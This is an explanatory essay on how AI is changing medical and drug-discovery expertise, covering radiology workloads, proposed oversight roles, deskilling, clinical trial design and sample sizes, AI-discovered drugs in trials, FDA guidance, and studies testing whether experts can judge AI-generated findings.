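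In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists estimates a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists, or about 2,300 doctors. The number of consultants has grown by 3.9% a year over the past five years, but demand for complex scans has grown faster, so each consultant now faces about 10% more of these scans than five years ago. Three-quarters of departments use AI. Among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters said it had made no difference to their workload. The college began collecting these answers in September 2025, and the software has probably improved since.

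The forecast that radiologists would soon be unnecessary was wrong, at least on its timetable. But the figures are weaker evidence on whether their expertise is moving to new specialisms. Much of the demand for radiologists comes from ageing populations and greater use of scans. In the United States, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so most hospitals would have needed radiologists even if AI had read every image better. Radiology and pathology are still separate specialties, and radiologists still spend much of their time reading scans.

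Cancer treatment is a clearer example of work moving. Before radiotherapy, somebody must outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 81% of UK cancer centres now have AI draw the outlines, which an oncologist then checks. Of those centres, 76% say this reduces their workload. An oncologist can see at once whether an outline fits the scan, so checking one is much quicker than drawing it. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI tools that flag suspicious spots can slow down radiologists, who have to work out which findings are real.

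### What the new specialists would do

Some of the proposed work is managing AI agents. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing the analyses their agents ran overnight and then redirecting the agents. For instance, an analysis might show that patients who took a certain pill lived longer. The reviewer would need to ask whether doctors had given the pill mainly to patients who were already healthier, and have the agent compare patients who were equally ill.

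Other specialists would design the tests of AI's proposals. They would choose the cells, doses and comparisons, and decide beforehand which result would count as failure. These choices can affect how effective a drug appears. For example, if Google's team had tested the leukaemia drug KIRA6 only on the cells most sensitive to it, the drug would have looked much better than it did.

Another job would be auditing provenance, the record of where data came from, including whether a person or an AI model produced it. An auditor might trace a number in an AI system's answer back to the original hospital record or laboratory instrument. They could also check whether two supposedly separate datasets contain the same patients, which could lead the system to count the same evidence twice. Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, likewise expects jobs in testing AI tools and curating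 data (*AI Eroding Cognitive Skills in Doctors*).

Combining AI's results with other information about a patient is closest to what Jha and Topol proposed. In a later article, which Ridley describes in *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI?*, they suggested that radiologists interpret scans in the light of a patient's genes, anatomy and other data, and see patients together with the treating doctor. They hoped that a hospital would one day offer specialist training in "medical information management". If AI found a small spot on the lung of a smoker with weak lungs, the specialist would weigh the chance of cancer against the risk of a biopsy.

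Doctors wouldn't necessarily get all of these jobs. Tracing data mostly takes skill with databases, and a statistician may be better than a cardiologist at spotting an unfair comparison. Blease thinks we should prepare for a "post-doctor world" with a wider range of health professionals. Expertise may therefore move to new specialisms, but some of it would go to people who have never treated a patient.

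Employers have started to look for some of the new skills. In the survey that found the 6.6% pay rise, 39% of physicians said that proficiency with AI influences hiring decisions. The Royal College of Radiologists already counts evaluating and overseeing AI as part of a radiologist's job, though it complains that productivity measures tend to leave out this work.

A Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026 proposed a division of labour called "co-intelligence". According to The Medical Republic's *‘Co-intelligence’ approach urged as AI reshapes medical research*, AI would search and combine information, while researchers remained responsible for critical judgement, ethics and interpreting results in context. The Viewpoint's main example is rare disease, which affects up to 442 million people. Fewer than 3% of rare diseases have a known treatment. Researchers working with AI found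 unusual drug combinations that successfully treated two patients, one with POEMS syndrome, a blood disorder that damages nerves, and one with Castleman disease, which affects the lymph nodes.

The same approach now covers 74 million drug-disease pairs, and human experts refine the results and pick out those that make biological sense. At one minute per pair, one expert would need about 600 working years to review them all, so AI must do nearly all the screening, and the experts judge the pairs it ranks highest. The two recoveries are encouraging but, like Co-Scientist's leukaemia results, don't show how well the system screens.

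The Viewpoint recommends teaching researchers how language models work, how to instruct them and how to appraise their output, much as universities now teach statistics. It warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may lose the research skills they need to catch its errors. It also compares this training to teaching people to drive. But a medical researcher may take years to discover a mistake, far longer than the few seconds a driver usually needs to notice bad steering.

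### When a skill was safe to lose

That delay largely determines how much damage a faulty machine can do. If a machine handles *N* cases a day, a fault makes a share *e* of the results wrong, and nobody notices for *D* days, then

wrong results before anyone notices = *N* × *e* × *D*

A hospital's cell counter might process 500 samples a day. If a fault makes 10% of the counts wrong, 50 patients a day get a wrong count, which adds up to more than 18,000 if staff take a year to notice.

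Laboratory staff can notice faults quickly because they regularly run blood with known cell counts through the machine. This test is independent because the known counts don't come from the machine itself. If staff find a fault, they can switch to another machine or count cells under a microscope until somebody repairs it. Doctors could safely give up manual counting because there was an independent test, errors showed quickly and a fallback remained. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of the skills doctors need to work with AI, found worries about the fallback, including that doctors might be unprepared when the technology breaks down.

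Neglecting the skill of listening to the heart has been riskier. An ultrasound scan can independently show whether a murmur comes from a faulty valve. But doctors often order the scan because they heard a murmur, so a doctor who misses one may never find out. A test reveals errors reliably only if it is also used on some of the patients in whom the doctor, or the machine, found nothing.

AI's outputs in medicine meet these conditions to very different degrees.

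| AI output | Independent test | When errors show | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that slows leukaemia cells in a dish | Cell test | Within weeks | Specialists choose drugs to test |
| A patient matched to a clinical trial | Staff check the patient's records | Within days for wrong matches, perhaps never for missed patients | Staff read the records themselves |
| A new drug target | Trials of a drug aimed at it | After years | Specialists choose targets |
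| An explanation of why a drug failed | Further experiments, if anyone pays for them | After years, or never | Specialists' own explanations |
| A treatment for one patient with a rare disease | Often none | Soon if the patient gets worse, perhaps never if another drug would have worked better | A specialist, if one exists |

Only the cell test comes close to the blood count, provided the laboratory also tests some of the drugs that AI rejected. Mistakes in choosing drug targets take much longer to detect. Suppose a company starts 20 projects a year on targets that AI chose, and a fault in the system makes 10% of those choices wrong. If the first informative trial results take six years, the company will have started 12 projects on bad targets before anyone has reason to suspect the fault.

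In every row, the fallback is a person who can still do the work. For blood counts, enough laboratory staff kept their skill with the microscope. If all the specialists who now choose drug targets moved to managing agents, there might be nobody to take over when the agents went wrong. The move is therefore safest when some specialists keep doing the original work. This makes the case for new specialisms similar to the view that society must keep some people who can judge AI's proposals for themselves.

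### Supervising work one has never done

The main objection to this argument is that reviewers need knowledge that people used to gain by doing the work. Wu writes that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal scans and can often tell when something looks odd. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on expertise in medicine, describes a concern that trainees who hand tasks to AI lose the repetition and correction that build such skills. Latysheva was able to turn parts of her research process into written instructions for agents only because she already knew how to do the research.

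Supporters of the shift can reply that people already learn to supervise work they rarely do themselves. The director of a hospital laboratory may be responsible for thousands of tests a day and perform none of them. Directors learn how each test goes wrong. For instance, if red blood cells burst in the tube, they release potassium and make the patient's level look dangerously high. Outside bodies also check laboratories by sending them samples with known contents and comparing the results.

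Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford programme that evaluates medical AI, notes that pilots still practise flying manually and handling equipment failures in simulators, even though autopilot has made flying safer. He wants researchers to compare AI working alone with doctors and AI working together on each task, so that medical schools can decide which skills doctors must keep practising. According to Ophthalmology Times, eye specialists in London and safety experts at the airline Lufthansa have suggested that doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI.

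The reply is partly convincing. Laboratory directors show that a supervisor needn't perform every test. But pilots still practise flying by hand, which rather supports the objection, and somebody has to pay for that practice. Hospitals used to train beginners partly through routine work that had to be done anyway. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and Patrick O'Donnell (2026) warn that AI may be removing this way into healthcare jobs even where the jobs remain. Both run training programmes, so they have an interest here, but the UK figures suggest that training won't adapt by itself. Four-fifths of the doctors who lead radiology departments told the Royal College of Radiologists that staff shortages were already harming training.

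There is little direct evidence for or against this shift. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, expect that doctors may increasingly oversee and validate AI, but they found no systematic evidence on when AI erodes skills or whose skills it erodes.

Laboratory directors and pilots also learn from exercises in which the trainer knows the right answer. A laboratory can send a trainee a blood sample with a known potassium level and discuss the result the same afternoon. Someone learning to supervise AI's choice of drug targets could practise on old proposals whose outcomes are known, but for new ones the answer comes from clinical trials. A trainee who approved a target in 2026 might not learn until the mid-2030s whether it was a good choice.

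## The case that clinical trials can decide without expert opinion

People who would let clinical trials decide are less worried by that long wait. They argue that patients don't need anyone to predict which treatments will work, as long as somebody tests the treatments fairly. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that doctors at McMaster University in Canada named in the early 1990s, ranks expert opinion below randomised trials. In its strongest form, the view is that no opinion, whether from a professor or an AI system, should count as evidence that a treatment works.

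A trial can also show that a treatment works without a theory of how. Trials have repeatedly found that lithium prevents relapses in bipolar disorder, though researchers still disagree about how it does so. This is useful for judging AI's proposals, because the reasoning behind them may be long, hard to follow or wrong. Good writing can sway a reviewer, but it doesn't affect whether a drug beats a placebo (a dummy treatment) in a trial.

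### A confident mistake

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. To test whether the drugs did so, researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled people whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned each person to that drug or a placebo.

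Echt and colleagues reported the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Doctors could hardly have learned this from experience. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would typically have seen one or two die within ten months on the drugs, and perhaps one without them. Each death would have looked like a result of the heart disease being treated. An AI system trained on the medical literature of 1985 would probably have recommended the drugs too.

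### How a trial does the judging

If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it mostly to healthier or mostly to sicker patients, and the two groups will fare differently whatever the drug does. When a computer assigns patients at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and everything else, including causes of disease that nobody has discovered. Statisticians can calculate how large these differences are likely to be. If the two heart drugs had made no difference, deaths would split as unevenly as 63 to 26 in roughly one trial in 10,000.

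In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff treating them know who is getting the drug. Otherwise, their expectations could skew the results. For example, a common test for lung disease measures how much air a person can blow out after a deep breath, and someone who believes a new drug is working may blow harder. Blinding makes that belief about equally common in both groups, unless side effects reveal who is getting the drug. Researchers also register in advance which result will count as success, so that they can't pick the most favorable one afterwards.

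A reader who trusts this procedure can accept the verdict on the heart drugs without knowing any cardiology.

### The cost of testing everything

A trial large enough to give a clear answer needs a lot of patients. Suppose that a share *a* of patients have a heart attack or some other bad event without a drug, and a share *b* have one with it. The usual approximation is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

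The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level, which means that a useless drug would produce a statistically significant difference, in either direction, in only 5% of trials. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. By this formula, a trial needs about 900 patients per group, or 1,800 in total, to detect a fall in events from 20% to 15%.

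| Events without drug | Events with drug | Patients per group | Patients to test 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | about 39,000 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 | about 180,000 |
| 20% | 18% | about 6,000 | about 1.2 million |

Very effective drugs are fairly cheap to test, but most new drugs offer modest benefits, which cost more to detect. Santoro (2026), in an article on AI drug companies for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, puts the average phase 1 study at about $4 million, phase 2 at about $13 million, and phase 3 at $20 million and often far more. A hundred phase 3 trials would cost at least $2 billion.

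Even with unlimited money and patients, it would matter which candidates went into the trials. If only two of 100 candidates work, the trials should find one or both. Of the 98 that don't work, two or three will seem to help by chance, since 5% of trials of ineffective treatments give a false alarm and half of those point towards benefit. Most of the apparent successes would be false. If 20 of the 100 work, about 16 of the 18 apparent successes would be real. Repeating the trial for every apparent success would remove most of the false ones, and this costs little by comparison because only a few candidates get that far.

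Ethics also limits which candidates can be tested. If 98 of the 100 candidates are useless, about 88,000 people will take a drug that won't help them and may harm them. Ethics boards are supposed to refuse a trial unless the treatment has a reasonable chance of helping, and somebody has to judge whether it does.

So even if trials decide which treatments work, the candidates for testing still have to be chosen. According to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026), researchers at the drug company Novartis used AI to design 15 million possible compounds for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and made only about 60 of them in the laboratory. No trial will ever test the rest, so nobody will find out if one of them would have worked better than those 60.

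### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

Rentosertib is the most complete test so far of whether AI can find a new drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes using one AI system to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis.

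In a phase 2a trial, a small early form of phase 2, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, which is how much air patients could blow out. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

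That gap of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, because the disease normally makes lung capacity fall, but it comes from very few people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 17 patients took the placebo and 18 took each of three dosing schedules. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 14 millilitres in the placebo's favour to about 250 in the drug's. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of the three, and the best result among several small groups is usually partly due to luck.

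The phase 3 trial, which compares rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, should give a much clearer answer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which follows AI-discovered drugs through human trials, lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

According to the same tracker, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It succeeded in phase 3 trials with nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

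Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics identified it in 2020, using physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The company's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". The protein it targets was also well known, and Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a drug against it. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but it provides little evidence that AI can choose which protein to target, an ability that rentosertib's trial will test.

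Santoro wrote that AI-designed drugs had no phase 3 record yet, which is true only if zasocitinib doesn't count. He expected the first real evidence from phase 3 by the end of 2026. Besides rentosertib, the tracker lists an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. It is now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

Results from the earlier phases are mixed. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, which found that 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. The advantage is smaller against the FDA's estimate that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1. In phase 2, AI-discovered molecules succeeded about 40% of the time, close to the industry average. Few had got that far. If there were ten, four successes would be compatible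 with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Santoro's explanation is that AI is good at chemistry but much worse at understanding disease. A molecule that people tolerate well in phase 1 will still fail in phase 2 if the idea behind it is wrong, for instance if blocking the protein it targets doesn't slow the disease. Some of the failures fit this explanation. Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its lead programme in 2025 when early signs of benefit didn't last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

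Boston Consulting Group calculated that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review by Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), puts the chance for AI-discovered drugs at about 8–12%, the same as for other drugs. Boston Consulting Group assumed that AI-discovered drugs will do as well as others in phase 3. They might do worse if better chemistry gets more drugs based on mistaken ideas through phase 1. Too few have finished phase 3 for anyone to know.

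### The judgements inside a trial

A trial tests one drug at one dose in one group of patients, using one measure of success, and people choose all of these beforehand.

Bristol Myers Squibb's trial of admilparant, another drug for the same lung disease as rentosertib, illustrates how much can depend on the dose. About 1,255 adults took 60 milligrams, 120 milligrams or a placebo twice a day for a year. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity and the higher dose didn't. The company hasn't published the size of either effect, so the difference between the doses may be due to chance. But if the company had tested only the higher dose, the trial would have failed, and it might have abandoned the drug.

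The endpoint, the measurement that decides whether a drug has succeeded, matters just as much. If the heart-drug researchers had counted extra beats instead of deaths, encainide and flecainide would have passed. Trials often use such stand-ins because they give an answer sooner and with fewer patients. Lung capacity is a reasonable stand-in because people with the disease lose capacity as they get worse. But specialists needed years of patient data to learn this, and a stand-in that is reliable for one kind of drug may mislead for another.

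The choice of comparison can also change how impressive a drug looks. In two trials, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. This shows that the drug works, but it doesn't help a patient choose between zasocitinib and the pill already on sale, deucravacitinib. Takeda therefore compared the two drugs directly. Stein Gold, who led that trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The zasocitinib figure is about half that in the placebo trials, largely because "completely clear" is a harder standard than "clear or almost clear".

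Harms are harder to interpret than benefits, because researchers can't list them all in advance. AJMC (2026) reports serious adverse events in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on an older drug and under 1% on placebo. The extra events may be due to the drug, to chance, or to patients spending longer on zasocitinib than on placebo. Doctors have to go through the individual cases to see whether they have anything in common. Rare harms may not show up at all. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as one person in 1,000.

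Finally, someone has to decide which other patients the result applies to. Doctors stopped giving flecainide to people like those in the heart trial, but they still prescribe it for another rhythm disorder, atrial fibrillation, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. A doctor who applied the trial's result to every patient would deny the drug to people it helps. Rentosertib raises a similar question, because both its phase 2a and phase 3 patients are in China. Regulators elsewhere will have to judge whether people with different genes, other illnesses and different standard treatment would respond the same way.

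### What regulators ask for

In American drug approval, trials have replaced expert opinion as the evidence, but experts still have to read them. Since 1962, the law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. It defines this as evidence from which "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

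Regulators care fairly little about how a drug was discovered. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, excludes drug discovery. A company doesn't have to justify how its AI found a molecule, because the molecule has to pass the same tests as any other.

The guidance applies when a company uses an AI model's output as part of its evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company should define the question and the model's role in answering it, then rate the risk based on how far the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The higher the risk, the stronger the company's evidence should be that the model is reliable.

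One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials everyone stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. This would be a high-risk use because the model's output alone would determine who went home, and a mistake could kill someone.

Companies may want to go further and replace trials with predictions. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, expect pressure on the FDA to accept shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes no traditional trial of whether a drug works. Their Petrie-Flom Center essay, *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, proposes that regulators name the uncertainty each piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. They would accept laboratory data or a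 well-tested model when that is enough to resolve it, but insist on a randomised trial when nothing else can.

Epstein and Niazi argue that a trial may be unnecessary for, say, a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug. Chemists can compare the copy with the original so closely that a new trial of its benefits may add little. Niazi has long argued for dropping such trials, and the FDA has increasingly agreed. But Epstein and Niazi argue that no algorithm's confidence can substitute for a trial of a first drug against an Alzheimer's target that nobody has tested in people.

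The pressure for speed will come from patients as well as companies. Many people who learned in September 2026 that they had pulmonary fibrosis will die before rentosertib's results arrive. But smaller trials are more likely to miss a real benefit. If the trial that needed 900 patients per group had only 300, its chance of detecting a fall in events from 20% to 15% would drop from 80% to a little over a third. The result would be statistically significant only if the observed difference were at least about six percentage points, so every successful trial would exaggerate the true benefit of five points.

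Smaller trials would also make expert judgement more important, since regulators would have to rely more on what they already believed about the drug. Under Epstein and Niazi's proposal, somebody must judge how much uncertainty remains before deciding what kind of trial to require. They want companies to test their models against real patients' outcomes instead of other models, and to show reviewers the training data, the assumptions and the ways each model can fail. They also want monitoring to continue after approval. These safeguards are sensible, but they work only if the FDA has people who can find a model's flaws.

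### Widening the bottleneck

Google DeepMind calls the shortage of testing capacity a "validation bottleneck", and expects it to get worse as AI makes ideas easier to produce. One proposed solution is automated laboratories, where robots run experiments with little human help. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of these laboratories.

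Another option is to share existing laboratories. Public research bodies could rent bench space or equipment time to scientists who want to test an AI system's predictions. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and gives some independent scientists money for experiments and access to Co-Scientist. In the United States, a government programme called the Genesis Mission will open the national laboratories' facilities to universities and AI companies.

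These plans would help most with early tests. Automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some kinds of work, and Google DeepMind accepts that robots can't make cells grow faster. Robots also don't increase the number of patients available for trials. As with other screening, stricter tests would help more than extra compounds, because every compound that passes must then wait for animal and human trials, where the queue is longer and the costs are higher.

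Trials can also become more efficient. In a platform trial, researchers test several drugs at once against one shared comparison group, and add or drop drugs as results come in. If 100 candidates shared one comparison group of 900, the number of patients needed would fall from 180,000 to about 91,000. The British RECOVERY trial used a similar design for people in hospital with COVID-19. Doctors disagreed about whether steroids would help or harm these patients. Within about three months in 2020, the trial found that 22.9% of those given the cheap steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care alone.

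RECOVERY was fast because thousands of people were in hospital with the same disease and the outcome was clear within a month. Pulmonary fibrosis is much rarer and takes years to progress, so a platform trial would need fewer patients but would not save much time. Even RECOVERY could test only a small fraction of the drugs suggested for COVID-19, and the British government set up a panel of experts to recommend which ones to test.

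## Whether experts can tell good AI findings from bad ones

The panel that recommended drugs for RECOVERY had to predict which ones would work. Researchers can measure how well experts make such predictions, but they have run few direct tests of how well experts judge medical findings produced by AI. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as guessing how an experiment turned out or diagnosing a written case with AI advice.

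### Checking an AI system's report

Edison Scientific built an AI system called Kosmos to analyse scientific data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question. Its agents write code, read papers and propose explanations for up to 12 hours, and then it writes a report of its findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts didn't see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to analyse the data or search the literature themselves.

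They upheld 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The low score for interpretations is the most interesting result, but it is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

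In one analysis, Kosmos drew an unsupported conclusion from correct numbers. The system studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and correctly found signs that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out that the cells were also making new ones. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. The same amount can result from fast production and fast use or from slow production and slow use, so the data couldn't rule out new production. Mitchener and colleagues point out this error themselves, but a reader would need to understand the limits of the measurement to spot it.

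The experts' verdicts are the yardstick in this study, so it can't reveal the experts' own mistakes. Let *t* be the share of statements that are really true, *a* the share of true statements that the experts uphold, and *b* the share of false statements that they uphold by mistake. Then

share upheld = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

If the experts uphold 90% of true statements and 20% of false ones, a result of 79.4% means that about 85% of the statements are true. If they uphold 95% of true statements and 50% of false ones, the same result means that only about 65% are true. Researchers could estimate both rates by including some statements that they already know to be true or false.

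Checking a whole run this way would be impractical. Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers per run, and at the 15 minutes per paper that Mitchener and colleagues assume, an expert would need 375 hours, or more than two months of full-time reading. Kosmos links every statement to its source, which makes checking much faster, but a checker who reads only those sources may miss papers that contradict them.

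### Five targets for liver fibrosis

The best-known comparison of an expert's choices with an AI system's comes from Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford. Peltz studies liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, and was looking for drugs that act on proteins controlling which genes are active. The AI system, Co-Scientist, suggested three such proteins as targets, and Peltz chose two others after reviewing the literature. His team then tested drugs against all five on liver organoids treated with a substance that causes scarring.

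Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, report that drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced the scarring, while drugs against Peltz's two targets did not. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. The drug against Co-Scientist's third target didn't work and was toxic to the cells. Google DeepMind presents this as a win for Co-Scientist over a scientist with decades of expertise.

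Five targets are too few to show which of the two chooses better. Two of the five worked. There are ten ways to pick two targets out of five, and in three of them both targets are Co-Scientist's. So even if Peltz and Co-Scientist were equally good at choosing, Co-Scientist would have had both successes 30% of the time. Suppose two-thirds of the AI's targets work and one-third of the expert's do. A study would need about 30 targets from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the formula for trial sizes in the previous section.

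The comparison was also less even than it sounds, because the team tried three drugs against one of Co-Scientist's successful targets but only one against each of Peltz's. A target can be sound even if the first drug against it fails. Peltz had a good reason to choose one of his targets, since drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease, so the results may be wrong for some of the drugs. Gottweis and colleagues also write that experts selected the three AI hypotheses from those that Co-Scientist ranked highest, so people helped make the AI's choices too.

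Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to compare AI proposals directly. The experts set difficult problems in their own fields and, for 11 of them, ranked the answers of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 problems, chance alone typically moves the average by about a third of a point. The experts may have seen little difference between the answers, or they may have disagreed about which were better. Since these were open problems, the rankings can't show whether the experts preferred the ideas that were right.

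### Predicting results

Another way to measure scientific judgement is to ask people to predict an experiment's result. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, a test of this kind for neuroscience. Each question showed the summary of a real paper beside a copy with a different but plausible result, so guessing would score 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took part picked the real summary 63% of the time, and language models did so 81% of the time. The neuroscientists with the most relevant expertise scored only 66%.

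Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *SciPredict*, with 405 questions about experiments in biology, physics and chemistry from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, but most asked for a number or an explanation. Experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, with 25.3%.

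The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they were right. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how predictable the result was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions with the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those with the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, but they did better on questions that the experts had rated as predictable. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to when to trust a model than the model's own ratings.

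This is probably the best evidence that experts have something to add, but it applies to a minority of questions. If the experts were right about 80% of the time on their top-rated questions, at least 5% of the time on the rest and 20% of the time overall, then at most a fifth of the questions had the top rating. On most of the others, the experts could be well calibrated only by admitting that someone had to run the experiment.

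The models in SciPredict are also about a year old. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer ones in November, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent had eight hours, a web connection and scientific software to rank a set of experiments by their results, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each made. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best agent scored 0.478 on the public tasks, and giving GPT-6 Astra more computing time didn't detectably help. Tu and colleagues chose most of those tasks partly by how hard GPT-6 Astra found them, so the scores depend on that selection. But nearly all the agents also beat chance on 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which no model had helped to select. These scores can't be compared with the experts' scores in SciPredict, because the tasks and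 scoring differ.

The experts' advantage in calibration may not last. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental results and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about three times in four. But their probability estimates were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, mainly because the estimates were too low.

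Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller model on tens of thousands of past results and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. They measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the best version of the trained model scored 0.177. When they left one field of biology out of the training, the model's calibration largely carried over to that field, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones didn't. Training like this could remove the experts' advantage in fields with thousands of known results, but it may help much less with a new kind of explanation.

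### When the AI is wrong

In those tests the experts formed their own judgments, but a doctor who reviews an AI system's recommendation already knows its conclusion, and automation bias may lead them to agree too readily.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

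In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
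| Drug works (105 physicians) | Hardly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless (118 physicians) | Hardly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

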